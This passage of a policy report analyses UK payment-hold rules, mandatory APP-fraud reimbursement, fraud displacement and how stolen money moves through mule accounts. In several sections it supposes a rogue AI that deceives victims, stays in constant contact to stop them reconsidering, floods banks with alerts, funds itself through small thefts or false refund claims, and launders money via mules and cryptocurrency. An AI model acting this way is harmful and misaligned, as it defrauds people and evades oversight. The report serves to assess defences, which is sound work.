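The regulations set the maximum delay in business days. A bank that receives an order at 10 on Monday morning can hold it until the end of Friday, about 110 hours later. If the order arrives at the same time on Thursday, the bank can hold it until the end of the following Wednesday, about 158 hours later. People often call this a 72-hour hold, but 72 hours is the difference between the old deadline and the new one when no weekend or bank holiday intervenes. The government's press release, *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*, says more carefully that the rules extend the maximum delay by 72 hours.

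The PSP must tell the payer that it has delayed the payment, why, and what it needs from them. It has to do this as soon as possible, and by the end of the next business day at the latest, unless telling them would be illegal. It also has to cover any interest or charges the payer incurs because of the delay, even if the payment turns out to be fraudulent.

The rule covers only sterling payments within the UK that the payer has authorised. It excludes card payments and international transfers, so a British bank could not have used it to hold transfers like Fideuram's to China and Hong Kong. All but the smallest businesses can also agree with their bank that the rule won't apply to them. Evans and Patel, two barristers, suggest in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024) that some banks may write this opt-out into their standard terms.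 That would remove the hold from many of the companies that BEC thieves target.

### What counts as reasonable grounds

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British banks, set out how it understood the test in a draft of its guidance, FCA's *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024). A suspicion needs some factual basis, but the bank doesn't have to know that there has been a fraud. The draft lists signs that could support a suspicion, none of them decisive alone:

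- The payment goes to a new recipient and is out of character in its purpose, size or frequency.
- The name on the receiving account doesn't match the name the payer gave.
- The receiving bank or the police report that the account has quickly passed on earlier payments for no clear reason.
- The payer won't explain what they did to check the recipient.

Evans and Patel ask how far statistics can support a suspicion, for example whether a bank may hold every cryptocurrency purchase if 1 per cent of them follow a fraud. HM Treasury's memorandum says that a bank can't use the power against whole categories of payment. It needs grounds to suspect the particular payment.

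The FCA (2024) finalised its guidance after receiving 23 written responses to the draft. According to Grant Thornton's *Final guidance on delayed payments to prevent APP fraud*, a payment service provider has to release a payment as soon as its enquiries show that it should, and can't make a policy of waiting until the fourth day.

The rules are less clear about a customer who never replies. Evans and Patel write that, on one reading, the bank must pay when the fourth business day ends. But silence can be a sign of fraud. The bank can still refuse the payment if making it would be illegal or if the account's terms allow a refusal, because the new power leaves its existing rights to refuse intact.

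### What a hold gives people time to do

A payment hold gives the victim time to reconsider. Someone who has spent an hour on the phone with a supposed police officer may think differently after a night's sleep or after talking to their daughter. The hold costs the bank almost nothing, but it works only if the victim spends some time away from the attacker.

A payment delay gives bank staff time to ask how the customer got the account details or to suggest calling the real solicitor. The notice that the law requires can start that conversation, but it may also help the attacker, because a deceived customer may forward it and ask what to say. An AI system could then write a tailored answer to each of the bank's stated reasons within seconds.

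A delay also gives other banks and victims time to report the receiving account. In the case of the Missouri mule account, the freeze prompted by one victim later gave the bank a reason to question the Oregon city's wire. The FCA's draft asks the payer's bank to tell the receiving bank about a hold, which should help the payer's bank investigate and keep the receiving bank from duplicating the work.

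The receiving bank has much less time to review a payment once the money has arrived. It must make the money available immediately, which normally means within two hours, according to the FCA's draft. It can delay longer to comply with money-laundering law, but the draft describes the threshold for doing so as high. An attacker that has persuaded the payer's bank to release a payment can therefore still benefit from moving fast.

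### Longer holds elsewhere

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, lets the police order banks to restrict a person's accounts for up to 30 days if officers have reason to believe that the person is about to send money to a scammer. The police can extend the order up to five times. They can also impose it on a victim who insists that nothing is wrong, a situation the British rule handles less well.

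Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act, passed in February 2025, protects the firms it regulates from being sued over proportionate steps they take to disrupt a suspected scam while they investigate it. This protection lasts for up to 28 days. The Act applies to an industry only once the government has designated it.

Both periods are several times longer than a British hold. But Singapore's version needs a police officer to consider each case, which makes it hard to use against thousands of frauds at once.

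### An attacker that stays in touch

Nobody appears to have published figures on how often payments held under the British rule turn out to be fraudulent, or how often customers insist on paying after a warning. An illustrative calculation can still show what the answer depends on.

Suppose a deceived customer has a 1 per cent chance each hour of realising the truth. The chance of realising it during a 72-hour payment hold is 1 − 0.99⁷², or 51.5 per cent. If an AI system halved the hourly chance by keeping in constant contact and answering every doubt at once, the chance of realising it during the hold would fall to 30.3 per cent.

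| Length of hold (illustrative) | 1 per cent chance per hour | 0.5 per cent chance per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 21.4 per cent | 11.3 per cent |
| 72 hours | 51.5 per cent | 30.3 per cent |
| 110 hours (Monday morning to the end of Friday) | 66.9 per cent | 42.4 per cent |
| 30 days | 99.9 per cent | 97.3 per cent |

Halving the hourly chance that the victim discovers the fraud has almost the same effect as halving the length of the hold. The attacker can't shorten the hold, so it would do better to lower that chance. Some human scammers already do this by keeping a victim on the phone until the money has gone. Software might be able to do it for four days with each of a thousand victims, which a person can't.

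The calculation overstates the benefit of long holds, which in the 30-day row appear to defeat even a persistent attacker. It assumes that every victim would eventually see the truth. If a fifth never would, no hold could catch more than 80 per cent by waiting alone. It also assumes that the chance of reconsidering is the same every hour, when most people probably reconsider at particular moments, such as when a friend asks about the money.

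A call from the bank could be one of those moments. If the bank speaks once during a 72-hour hold to each customer who is still deceived, and persuades half of them, the hold would protect 76 per cent of the ordinary scammer's victims and 65 per cent of the AI system's. The gap would fall from 21 percentage points to 11. The attacker could reduce this benefit by coaching victims for the call. Even so, one good conversation may protect more people than extending the hold by a day.

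Victims can also protect one another. If ten victims are paying into the same account and each has the lower, 0.5 per cent chance per hour of realising it is a fraud, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one will realise within 24 hours. If that person reports the account, the banks have a reason to stop the other nine payments while they are on hold. An attacker can avoid this by using a separate account for each victim, but then it needs ten times as many accounts.

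### Why there is so little evidence

The FCA planned to collect data on held payments, including how many there were, how long they were held, what happened to them and how much fraud the holds prevented. In its draft, the FCA said it would start with voluntary requests to firms and decide on a permanent arrangement later.

Before the rule took effect, the Regulatory Policy Committee (2024), which checks the quality of the government's impact assessments, rated the monitoring plan "weak". In its opinion, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, the committee said the plan needed more detail on what data the FCA would collect and how it would use them to judge whether the rule worked.

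According to the committee's opinion, UK Finance estimated that between 2.7 million and 16.4 million payments would raise a potential fraud alert, or 0.04 to 0.24 per cent of all payments. The opinion doesn't give the period these figures cover. A spreadsheet error had put the number at 16 million to 27 million in an earlier version of the assessment. The Treasury then had to divide the alerts between scams and "false flags", and the committee wanted it to explain how much of that split was based on data and how much on UK Finance's judgement.

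HM Treasury's memorandum puts the hold's expected net benefit at £115.5 million over ten years, with a range of £38.5 million to £231 million. That averages less than £12 million a year, about 2 per cent of the APP losses that UK Finance counted in 2025. The government therefore seems to have expected only a small improvement from the hold, even against human attackers.

Even with better data, it would be hard to tell which payment holds were false alarms. When a bank holds a payment and then releases it, the payment may have been legitimate, or a deceived customer may have insisted on it. The two cases look the same until someone reports fraud, and victims of investment scams can take years to do so. A bank could therefore count many false alarms when some of them were victims it had failed to convince.

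### When there are more alerts than staff

A bank needs staff to phone every customer, and Rivner thinks attackers have begun to exploit that limit. He describes an attack in which thousands of a small bank's customers get calls in one afternoon that appear to come from the bank's number. The callers are AI agents, or people using cloned voices. They persuade customers to share a passcode or visit a copy of the bank's website, then change the account's password and phone number, switch off alerts and transfer the money out.

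Rivner compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a website so much traffic that it stops working. Here the website stays up, but the bank can no longer make decisions. Legitimate payments wait in the queue while some fraudulent ones get through. He says this is already happening at scale but doesn't name any affected banks.

Suppose a bank can review 600 alerts a day and normally gets 500, and such an attack adds 5,000 more in one day. Staff review 600 of the 5,500 that day, leaving 4,900. Each day after that, they can clear the usual 500 new alerts and only 100 from the backlog, so catching up takes another 49 working days, or nearly ten weeks.

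No British payment hold lasts nearly that long. If staff review the oldest alerts first, the position at each legal deadline is as follows.

| Deadline for payments ordered on the day of the attack | Alerts reviewed | Alerts not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| End of the next business day, when the bank needs reasonable grounds | 1,200 | 4,300 |
| End of the fourth business day, when the hold must end | 3,000 | 2,500 |

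The earlier deadline may do more damage than the later one. Under the FCA's draft guidance, a payment service provider that hasn't established reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the end of the next business day will need to make the payment. If only a person can establish those grounds, the bank can't hold the payments behind the 4,300 unread alerts past that deadline. It would have to make them or find some other basis for refusing.

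Staff can review the largest payments first, rather than taking alerts in order. This limits the money lost, though an attacker who expected it would keep each theft small. To review all 5,500 alerts before the last deadline, the bank would have to review 1,100 a day for five days, which might be possible with overtime and staff borrowed from other departments. Rivner recommends that banks plan for a surge and find out in advance what volume would overwhelm their manual reviewers.

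The attack in Rivner's article is mostly unauthorised fraud, since the attacker logs in and sends the money. The British hold doesn't apply to such payments, but delay may be more useful against them than against an APP scam, because the real customer never wanted to pay and will say so as soon as the bank reaches them. The attacker changes the phone number first to prevent this. Rivner therefore advises banks not to verify a payment through a number "changed five minutes ago", and to consider delaying large payments after any sensitive change to an account.

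### Letting software decide

One reply to Rivner is that most alerts don't need a human reviewer. Software can score each payment in a fraction of a second and hold the riskiest, and it can score 5,500 payments as easily as 500. The regulations don't require a person to form the suspicion.

Rivner largely agrees, and his company sells a version of this answer. The company claims to resolve more than 88 per cent of alerts automatically. If that rate held during the illustrative attack, staff would have 660 alerts to review instead of 5,500. They would review 600 on the first day and the remaining 60 on the second.

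But the figure is a supplier's claim about alerts in general, whereas an attack would probably consist of payments designed to look like the ones the software approves. If the software wrongly cleared 2 per cent of the 5,000 extra payments, 100 thefts would go through without anyone checking them.

Automated holds don't remove the need for staff either. The FCA's draft says that a bank will probably need to let customers whose payments are held reach a person in real time, such as by phone. If software held all 5,000 extra payments and one customer in five rang to ask why, the bank would get 1,000 calls. Some callers would be victims whom a good conversation could save, and they would wait in the same queue as people trying to pay their rent.

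A bank may also have to justify what its software did. Evans and Patel note that grounds have to be objectively reasonable, and that AI systems often can't explain their scores. If a court or ombudsman found that the bank had no reasonable grounds, the bank might owe the customer more than interest and charges. A trader whose incoming payments had all stopped might also try to sue, though the barristers think that claim would be difficult.

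A blanket limit avoids most of these problems because it doesn't try to identify fraud. If a bank let customers send no more than £1,000 a day to new recipients, an attacker who deceived 5,000 customers could take at most £5 million on the first day, however well it imitated the bank. The limit applies even if nobody suspects fraud and no staff review the payment, and the attacker gains nothing by learning how it works. Its main weakness is that a patient attacker can come back the next day, though the wait also gives the victim time to think.

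British banks have less freedom to impose blanket delays. They can't use the new power for a whole category of payments, so holding every large first payment for four days would break the law. But Regulation 86 gives them until the end of the next business day to make any ordinary payment, so a bank could hold every large first payment overnight without having to suspect anyone.

The reply to Rivner therefore holds for the problem of alert volume. A flood of alerts overwhelms a bank that needs a person to read each one. A bank that has set automatic limits beforehand can keep most of its money from moving until staff catch up, though the limits also stop a great many people who have done nothing wrong.

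### The cost to honest payers

False alarms are unavoidable because fraud is rare. Suppose 200 payments in every million are fraudulent, and software flags 90 per cent of those and 0.2 per cent of honest payments. It will flag 180 fraudulent payments and about 2,000 honest ones, or roughly 11 honest payments for each fraud. If a bank under attack makes the software more cautious, it will stop more honest customers, although the ratio of false alarms to detected frauds may fall during the attack because more of the payments are fraudulent.

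The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) estimated the cost of such delays when the regulator was preparing the reimbursement requirement, which gives PSPs a reason to hold more payments. The regulator had no data on false alarms, so it assumed that PSPs would delay 10, 20 or 30 honest payments for every fraudulent one. In its middle case, 20 honest payments are each delayed by three working days, and the payers lose interest at 8 per cent a year. With about £500 million of fraud a year, £10 billion of honest payments would be delayed, at a cost of £9.6 million. The low and high cases give costs of £2 million and £30 million.

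These sums are small for a whole country, partly because they include only interest. A late payment costs most people nothing but is disastrous for a few. The regulator acknowledged that some delays might carry a substantial penalty, but it had no evidence to estimate how many.

House buyers are the clearest example. A buyer sends an unusually large sum to a solicitor they may never have paid before, which fits the first sign of fraud on the FCA's list. The Missouri buyer's payment fits it too, so a bank that never held such payments would let some of the largest thefts through. But if the bank holds a genuine payment, the buyer may miss the completion date, and other people's moves may depend on the same money.

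The bank would have to pay any interest or charges that the buyer owed because of the hold. HM Treasury's memorandum says this liability doesn't cover lost opportunities, such as a missed gain on an investment. A buyer who lost the house because the seller gave up waiting would probably get nothing for that under the rule, unless the bank had held the payment without reasonable grounds.

Small businesses face a similar risk when a supplier won't release goods until the money arrives. The larger ones can opt out of the rule, but they then lose its protection. As a compromise, Evans and Patel suggest that a company and its bank agree to limit holds to payments above a certain size. Routine invoices would then go through on time, while the bank could still stop a payment large enough to ruin the company.

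House buyers can't opt out, but they usually know weeks ahead that a large payment is coming. A bank could invite them to register the payment early, call the solicitor on an independently sourced number and confirm the account details before the money is due. The check would take as much staff time as a hold, but the bank could do it on a quiet day and without a deadline set by an attacker.

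## Mandatory reimbursement and whether it makes banks adapt

Holding and investigating payments costs a bank money and annoys its customers. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) designed the UK's reimbursement requirement to make this worthwhile, by making banks pay for many of the scams they fail to stop. The hardening view relies on this kind of pressure. The UK is a good place to test whether it works, because the requirement took effect on a known date, 7 October 2024, and Frontier Economics has evaluated its first year.

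### What the rule requires

The rule protects individuals, small charities and microenterprises, which are businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. It covers scam payments between UK accounts made through Faster Payments, which carries most everyday transfers, or CHAPS, which carries large or urgent ones. A bank must refund up to £85,000 per claim, but it may deduct an excess of up to £100.

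The bank can refuse a refund if the customer, through gross negligence, failed to meet the "consumer standard of caution". Frontier Economics lists what the standard expects of customers:

- They consider clear warnings that a payment is probably a scam.
- They report the scam promptly, and within 13 months of the last payment.
- They answer the bank's reasonable questions about the claim.
- They report the scam to the police if asked, or let the bank do so.

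Neither the standard nor the excess applies to a customer whose vulnerability made it materially harder to resist the scam.

The rule excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers within one bank and payments for unlawful purposes. It also excludes civil disputes, such as a complaint about shoddy building work, and transfers to an account the customer controls. Banks disagree about what control means. If a scammer talks a customer through opening a trading account and then empties it, the customer may say they never controlled it, while the firm running it says they did.

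The sending and receiving banks split the cost of each refund equally.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a man gets a call from someone posing as his bank's fraud department and sends £9,000 to a "safe account" at another bank. He realises the next morning that the call was a scam.

1. He reports the scam to his own bank.
2. His bank notifies the receiving bank within two hours, which may give it time to freeze whatever is left.
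3. His bank decides whether the rule covers the payment and whether he met the standard of caution. It has five business days, but it can pause the clock while it waits for information. It must close the claim by the end of the 35th business day after his report.
4. His bank deducts the £100 excess and pays him £8,900.
5. The receiving bank pays his bank half of that, £4,450.

Both banks owe their share of the reimbursement even if neither did anything wrong. The receiving bank still owes its half when the mule opened the account with genuine documents and nothing about the account looked odd.

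Small changes to the story would greatly change how much the banks owed. If the man had lost £120,000, they would have owed him at most £85,000. If the caller had given him a foreign account number, the banks would have owed him nothing under the rule. A British house buyer who lost as much as the Missouri buyer would be entitled to less than a tenth of the money back.

Claims above the cap have been rare so far. In the first year, the firms in the evaluation received 108 refundable claims above it, and the cap left £5.3 million of victims' losses unreimbursed. The regulator had originally proposed a cap of £415,000, which would have covered £4.9 million of that. Investment scams often involve large sums and are often discovered late, so the cap may affect more people as those claims arrive.

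### Whose incentives changed

Many large banks had refunded victims since 2019 under a voluntary code. In 2023 the code's members refunded 68 per cent of what their customers lost to APP scams, while most other firms refunded far less. Generally, the sending bank covered the refund and the receiving bank paid nothing.

The table shows who pays for a £10,000 scam that the new rule covers, ignoring the excess.

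| Bank | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sending bank that refunded victims under the code | £10,000 | £5,000 |
| Sending bank that did not refund victims | Nothing | £5,000 |
| Receiving bank | Usually nothing | £5,000 |

The rule therefore halved the cost of such a scam to a sending bank that would have refunded it anyway. Frontier Economics acknowledges that this could weaken some firms' incentive to prevent fraud. If liability makes banks improve their defences, the clearest improvements should be in how all banks screen incoming money and how firms outside the code screen outgoing payments, while code members should have changed their outgoing checks least.

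### What the banks changed

The evaluators asked 23 PSPs what they had done about APP scams since April 2023, and interviewed 11 PSPs and 14 other organisations. Twenty of the 23 had increased their own monitoring of outgoing payments. Around 15 had changed their warnings to customers, around 12 intervened with customers more often, and eight had introduced holds or pauses for risky payments. Firms dealt with incoming money mostly by trying to spot mule accounts sooner. Some also turned away applicants whose behaviour resembled that of known scammers.

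One firm outside the code gave the most direct evidence that liability mattered. It had expected the rule to raise its losses from a relatively small amount to £15 million or £20 million a year. After a review led by its chief executive, the firm built new detection models, began holding suspicious payments and monitored incoming money more closely. It told Frontier Economics that reducing its financial exposure, "to be brutally honest, was the main driver behind the investment". Its losses were about 50 per cent below forecast, although the forecast may have been too pessimistic.

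Code members described their outgoing checks differently. One large bank had planned a new detection system and a specialist team before the rule, and said the rule had not changed those plans. But it said the equal split had strengthened the internal case for spending on mule detection. This is the pattern expected from the table. The banks' testimony carries some weight because they dislike paying refunds and so have little reason to exaggerate how well the rule works.

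The difference between the two groups was small, though. The evaluators counted about eight significant increases in activity per firm outside the code and about seven per member, and they had to judge significance from written answers. Firms outside the code may also have been catching up from a weaker position.

One code member has added an indicator to its app that shows customers, in real time, whether the bank is calling them. Even if a cloned voice sounds exactly like a bank adviser, the customer can see in the app that the bank isn't on the line. Like a callback, this relies on a channel the caller doesn't control. By the bank's own account, the indicator and some new detection rules helped to cut reports of bank impersonation scams by more than 70 per cent, but that figure doesn't separate the effects of the two measures. The indicator can't expose a caller who claims to be from the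 police.

Other improvements depend on staff. A large payment service provider spent £3.6 million expanding its scam-prevention team to speak to more customers before their payments went out. It said that in 2025 it detected 53 per cent of attempted scams by value before the payments were complete. Firms told the evaluators that convincing one customer that they are being scammed can take several calls, some hours long, and that some customers still refuse to believe it.

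### How far fraud fell

Frontier Economics measured losses using monthly data from 19 payment service providers that account for 95 per cent of Faster Payments volume, then scaled the results up to the whole market. It dated each scam by when the payment happened. It compared April to December 2023 with the 12 months from October 2024, and treated the nine months between as a transition because banks by then knew the final rules and could prepare.

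Recording each scam under the date of its payment makes recent months look better than they were, because some victims have yet to report. For both periods, the evaluators therefore counted only losses that victims reported within six months of the payment. This captured 80 per cent of the losses reported for the 2023 period. They also adjusted for the peak in scams every summer.

On this measure, losses fell by £6.1 million a month, or £73 million a year, a drop of about 21 per cent. The monthly fall ranged from £5.5 million to £7.2 million when Frontier Economics tried a longer or shorter transition period, or adjusted only for July. Losses for every £1 million sent fell by 36 per cent, from £181 to £116. This percentage fall was larger than the one in total losses because people were sending more money overall. Impersonation and invoice scams were among the types that clearly declined.

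The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, then rose to 44,600 in June 2025, above its 2023 peak. Much of the increase came from purchase scams, in which someone pays a modest sum for goods that never arrive. A single small payment to a stranger rarely looks unusual, and one PSP described its ability to prevent such scams as "almost non-existent".

By contrast, UK Finance's figure for domestic scams against consumers over Faster Payments rose from £384 million in 2024 to £461 million in 2025. This is partly because UK Finance counts claims when they close, and investment scams may take 18 months on average to surface. Frontier Economics showed that its own data also rise when it dates them by claim.

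But slow investment scams can't explain the whole difference. Even without them, UK Finance's total was 21 per cent higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. Romance scams also surface slowly, which may account for some of the rise. Fraud may also have picked up late in 2025. The evaluation's data stop in September of that year, and a 12-month average can hide an increase at the end.

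More recent figures are hard to interpret too. The regulator's dashboard (PSR, 2026) shows that refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most since the rule began, even though firms closed 6 per cent fewer refundable claims than in the third quarter of 2025. Larger refunds on fewer claims would fit many expensive investment scams coming to light late. If so, the evaluation's first-year figures left out some of the costliest cases.

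### What the fall cost

Banks refunded about as much in total as before, because customers lost less to fraud but banks refunded a larger share of the losses. Banks' other costs rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year. Most of the increase went on detecting and preventing fraud, and the rest on handling claims, disputes and reporting.

Subtracting those costs from the £73 million fall leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. Frontier Economics also gives a broader estimate that adds £18 million for scams not yet reported, assuming they fell as much as the others, and subtracts £39 million for growth in scam payments to foreign accounts. That estimate ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million.

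Individual firms differed widely from the averages. One firm's annual refund bill fell by £14 million and another's rose by £18 million. At one firm, the increase was 2.6 per cent of revenue, which is large enough for a board to notice.

### Whether liability caused the fall

The rule applied to the whole market at once, so the evaluators had no unaffected banks to compare against. Other defences changed at about the same time. The regulator extended Confirmation of Payee, the name-checking service, to more firms in October 2023 and October 2024, and longer payment holds became legal later that month.

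Frontier Economics thinks that most of the benefit of name checks came earlier, because the largest banking groups, which handle about 90 per cent of transactions, introduced them from 2020. This reasoning is sound for the market as a whole but weaker for the smaller firms that adopted the checks later, since some of them may also have been the firms where fraud fell furthest.

The best evidence for the rule is the difference between firms. If liability drove the improvement, the firms with the most fraud should have improved most, because they had the most to lose. The five PSPs that received the most fraud relative to their incoming payments cut that rate by between 52 and 94 per cent. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23 per cent, and some firms made no cut at all. Outgoing fraud followed a similar pattern. The five worst firms cut it by 43 to 88 per cent, while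 the five best ranged from a 36 per cent fall to a 64 per cent rise.

Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. Suppose two banks would each normally receive £200 of fraud per £1 million, but in 2023 a gang happened to favour one of them, which received £300 while the other received £100. If the gang then stops favouring that bank, its rate falls by a third and the other's doubles, even though neither bank has done anything.

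Luck of this kind doesn't explain why the average fell, because it only moves fraud from one bank to another. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the firms either, because those with the highest rates received 25 to 40 times as much fraud, relative to their payments, as those with the lowest. But it could have exaggerated the improvement at the worst firms. A better test would rank the firms by their fraud rates in 2022 and check whether the worst of them improved most between 2023 and 2025, because bad luck in 2023 would not affect the 2022 ranking.

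Frontier Economics argues that its estimate is, if anything, too low, because online payments were growing and AI was giving fraudsters better tools, so fraud might have risen without the rule. This is plausible, but the evaluators say they can't quantify it, so it adds little. Someone defending a failed rule could also say that fraud would otherwise have risen faster.

Liability probably made banks adapt, most clearly in how they screen the accounts that receive stolen money. The interviews and the differences between firms both support this, and regression to the mean can't explain what the banks said about their own budgets. The size of the rule's contribution to the £73 million is unknown.

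### Why published refund rates differ

The strength of the incentive depends on how much of the loss banks actually refund, and the published rates are far apart.

| Who calculated it | Period | Losses included | Share refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator | October 2024 to March 2026 | Claims that firms judged at least partly refundable | 88 per cent |
| The evaluators | January to September 2025 | All confirmed APP scams over Faster Payments | 65 per cent |
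| UK Finance | 2025 | All APP scams on personal accounts | 64 per cent |

The regulator's rate leaves out claims that firms rejected entirely. Consumers made about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months, and firms judged about 301,500 of them refundable. The rate is still below 100 per cent because it counts the excess and any loss above the cap as money not refunded. The evaluators' rate also includes losses that firms refused to refund and, for many firms, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

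The 88 per cent figure covers only victims whose claims qualify, so the 65 per cent figure is closer to a typical victim's chances. The dashboard compares its 88 per cent with the 61 per cent that UK Finance reported for 2024, which makes the improvement look larger than it was, though the PSR warns that the two are hard to compare. When the evaluators used one method for both periods, the rate rose from 54 to 65 per cent. UK Finance's rate fell from about 68 per cent in 2023 to 61 in 2024, then recovered to 64 in 2025, so on that measure victims were no better off than two years earlier.

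Reimbursement rates also vary between firms, from 21 per cent to 94 per cent. Every former code member refunded a larger share than any firm outside the code. Some of the variation reflects how firms record claims, or how many of their customers buy cryptocurrency. But a firm that refunds a fifth of its customers' losses has less reason to prevent them than one that refunds nearly all.

### Whether refunds make customers careless

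Refunds could also encourage fraud, because customers who expect their money back may take less care. Economists call this moral hazard. One payment service provider complained to the evaluators that a customer buying expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook no longer has any reason to check the seller.

There is little sign so far that the reimbursement rule has changed customers' behaviour. In a survey in January 2025, only 24 per cent of people knew about the rule, so few can have responded to it by then. Frontier Economics found that repeat claims had become more common, but the increase began before the rule and did not speed up afterwards.

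The regulator, the PSR, relies on a weaker argument. Firms have rejected only 3 per cent of claims for lack of care, and it takes this as a sign that customers are no less cautious. But that figure also depends on how willing banks are to accuse a customer of gross negligence. One bank had never done so because it considered the threshold extremely high, while another firm rejected 28 per cent of claims by value for lack of care.

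People could become more careless as more of them learn about refunds. In the same survey, 53 per cent of people who had received a refund were confident of getting another. The figure was 30 per cent among victims who had not received one and 25 per cent among people who had never been scammed.

Some customers may invent a scam to collect the refund. Firms rejected 0.5 per cent of claims by value for this reason, although it is hard to prove a claim is false within the deadlines. Suspected cases rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, but the increase came entirely from a few firms. A rogue AI could try this too, but it would need an accomplice with a real account to make the claim, and a second false claim from the same person would look more suspicious.

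### Liability in other countries

Few countries make banks pay whether or not they were at fault.

| Place | Main rule | If a deceived customer sends the money |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Reimbursement requirement, in force since October 2024 | Refund of up to £85,000, even if neither bank was at fault |
| EU | Payment Services Regulation, as negotiators agreed it in November 2025 | Refund if the fraudster posed as the customer's own bank |
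| Australia | Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 | Compensation if a firm failed in its duties |
| Singapore | Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024 | No refund under the framework |
| United States | Electronic Fund Transfer Act | No general right to a refund |

Singapore's framework covers phishing in which a thief uses stolen login details. It gives banks and phone companies a list of duties, such as imposing a 12-hour cooling-off period after a customer activates a new digital security token. If the bank breached a duty, it pays for the loss. If only the phone company did, the phone company pays. If neither did, the victim bears the loss.

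American law limits what consumers lose when someone else moves their money without permission. It generally doesn't help people who are tricked into sending the money themselves, although Zelle, a payment network owned by large banks, has required its members to refund victims of some impostor scams since 2023.

A bank in Singapore that has carried out every duty on the list owes nothing under the framework, even if thieves go on to rob many of its customers. It therefore has a strong reason to carry out those duties but less reason to look for better measures. A British bank has to refund victims whatever precautions it took, so it gains from any measure that costs less than the refunds it avoids. This difference matters more if attackers change their methods quickly, because officials have to rewrite a list of duties each time, whereas an obligation to refund applies to the new method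 immediately.

Rules based on fault have advantages too. They don't make a bank pay for a scam it had no realistic way to detect, and they can also hold other companies liable. Most British APP scams begin online or on phone networks, yet the UK rule doesn't make platforms or phone companies pay. The agreed EU text lets banks recover refunds from online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and left it up. Loss figures can't yet show which approach works better, because countries count scams differently.

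### What carries over to a rogue AI

A British bank owes the same refund whether a person or an AI system deceived the victim. If AI made scams more successful, banks' refund bills would rise without any change in the law, and it would be worth spending more on prevention. Banks can also act before the losses arrive, as did the firm that forecast a bill of £15 million or more.

But this pressure applies only to losses that banks must refund. The rule doesn't protect companies with ten or more staff, so it gives banks no direct reason to prevent most of the business email compromise in METR's estimate. A rogue AI could also still fund itself through small thefts that banks find cheaper to refund than to prevent. In mid-2025 banks were refunding about £20 million a month, and the thieves kept most of the money that those refunds replaced.

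Companies may still benefit indirectly from the screening of incoming money. Banks improved it because they now owe half of each refund to consumers, but the mule accounts that receive consumers' savings can also receive companies' supplier payments.

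## Where the fraud goes and how the money gets out

When British banks began screening incoming payments more closely, thieves gained a reason to send the money somewhere the screening didn't cover. The movement of fraud to channels or victims that a new defence doesn't cover is called displacement. If displacement were complete, the reimbursement requirement would have changed how people lose money without changing the total.

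### Whether British fraud moved

Displaced fraud would most likely move to payments the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics found that losses had risen steeply on payments to foreign accounts and to cryptocurrency exchanges (where people buy and sell cryptocurrency), both of which the rule excludes. The table shows both alongside the two main kinds of unauthorised fraud, which the rule also excludes.

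| Type of fraud | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| APP scams paid to foreign accounts | £21m | £60m | +£39m |
| APP scams paid to cryptocurrency exchanges | about £59m | about £153m | +£94m |
| Card fraud | £551m | £595m | +£44m |
| Remote banking fraud | £152m | £104m | −£48m |

The two kinds of APP scam together rose by £133 million, while scams over Faster Payments fell by £73 million a year. These figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the overall change in fraud.

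The £73 million fall is based on when victims paid, while the figures for foreign accounts are based on when the scam was reported, so some of the £60 million probably left victims' accounts before the rule existed. Many firms include payments to cryptocurrency exchanges in the data behind the £73 million, so growth in those payments has already made the measured fall smaller. Subtracting the growth shown in the cryptocurrency figures would count it twice.

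Cryptocurrency scams were also growing before the regulator finalised the rule in December 2023. According to Frontier Economics, losses grew faster in the nine months before the rule took effect and have fallen slightly since. That would be odd if the rule had caused the growth, although banks were already tightening their checks in those nine months and thieves may have responded. The estimate is rough because the evaluators scaled it up from 13 firms that handle just over half of Faster Payments.

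Losses on payments to foreign accounts are better evidence of displacement, because they were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023 and then nearly tripled. But even if displacement explained the whole £39 million, that would be only about half of the £73 million fall. The comparison is approximate because the figures are dated differently, but it suggests that the rule did more than move fraud abroad.

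Thieves may also be exploiting transfers between two accounts at the same bank, which the rule doesn't cover. Scams using these transfers rose from under 2,000 cases in 2023 to nearly 18,000 in 2025. Frontier Economics thinks the new cases were mostly small, and they are still few compared with the more than 480,000 cases over Faster Payments.

Most people the evaluators interviewed believed that fraud had at least partly moved, some of it to cards and cash withdrawals. One PSP said that when a system changes, "the fraudsters are there within a couple of days". Frontier Economics also cites Balasubramaniam, Mosk and Uettwiller's study of 1.19 million posts on cybercrime forums. The study found more discussion of workarounds after firms deployed anti-fraud technology, but this doesn't show that the workarounds succeeded.

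Banks can also cause displacement. Several told the evaluators that they had moved resources from fighting other kinds of fraud to dealing with APP scams, and this affected small firms most. Others said the new monitoring helped against every kind of fraud. Because both effects were present and card fraud was also rising for other reasons, the evaluators could not estimate how much of the increase in other kinds of fraud the rule had caused.

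Partial displacement is good for the public because total losses can still fall. It is less reassuring about a rogue AI, because banks have the most trouble recovering money that goes to foreign accounts or into cryptocurrency.

### How stolen money travels

A theft of £9,000 might go like this. The times are illustrative.

1. At 3 pm the victim sends the money to a mule account, where it arrives almost at once.
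2. At 3:10 the thief, using the mule's login, splits it between three accounts at other banks. The owners are "second-generation" mules, who receive money from another mule and not from a victim.
3. By 3:30 one of them has withdrawn cash, and the other two have paid a cryptocurrency exchange.
4. By 4 pm the thief has bought cryptocurrency and moved it out of the exchange.
5. At 9 the next morning the victim realises what has happened and calls the bank. The bank alerts the first receiving bank by 11, as the rule requires, but the account has been empty for nearly 20 hours.

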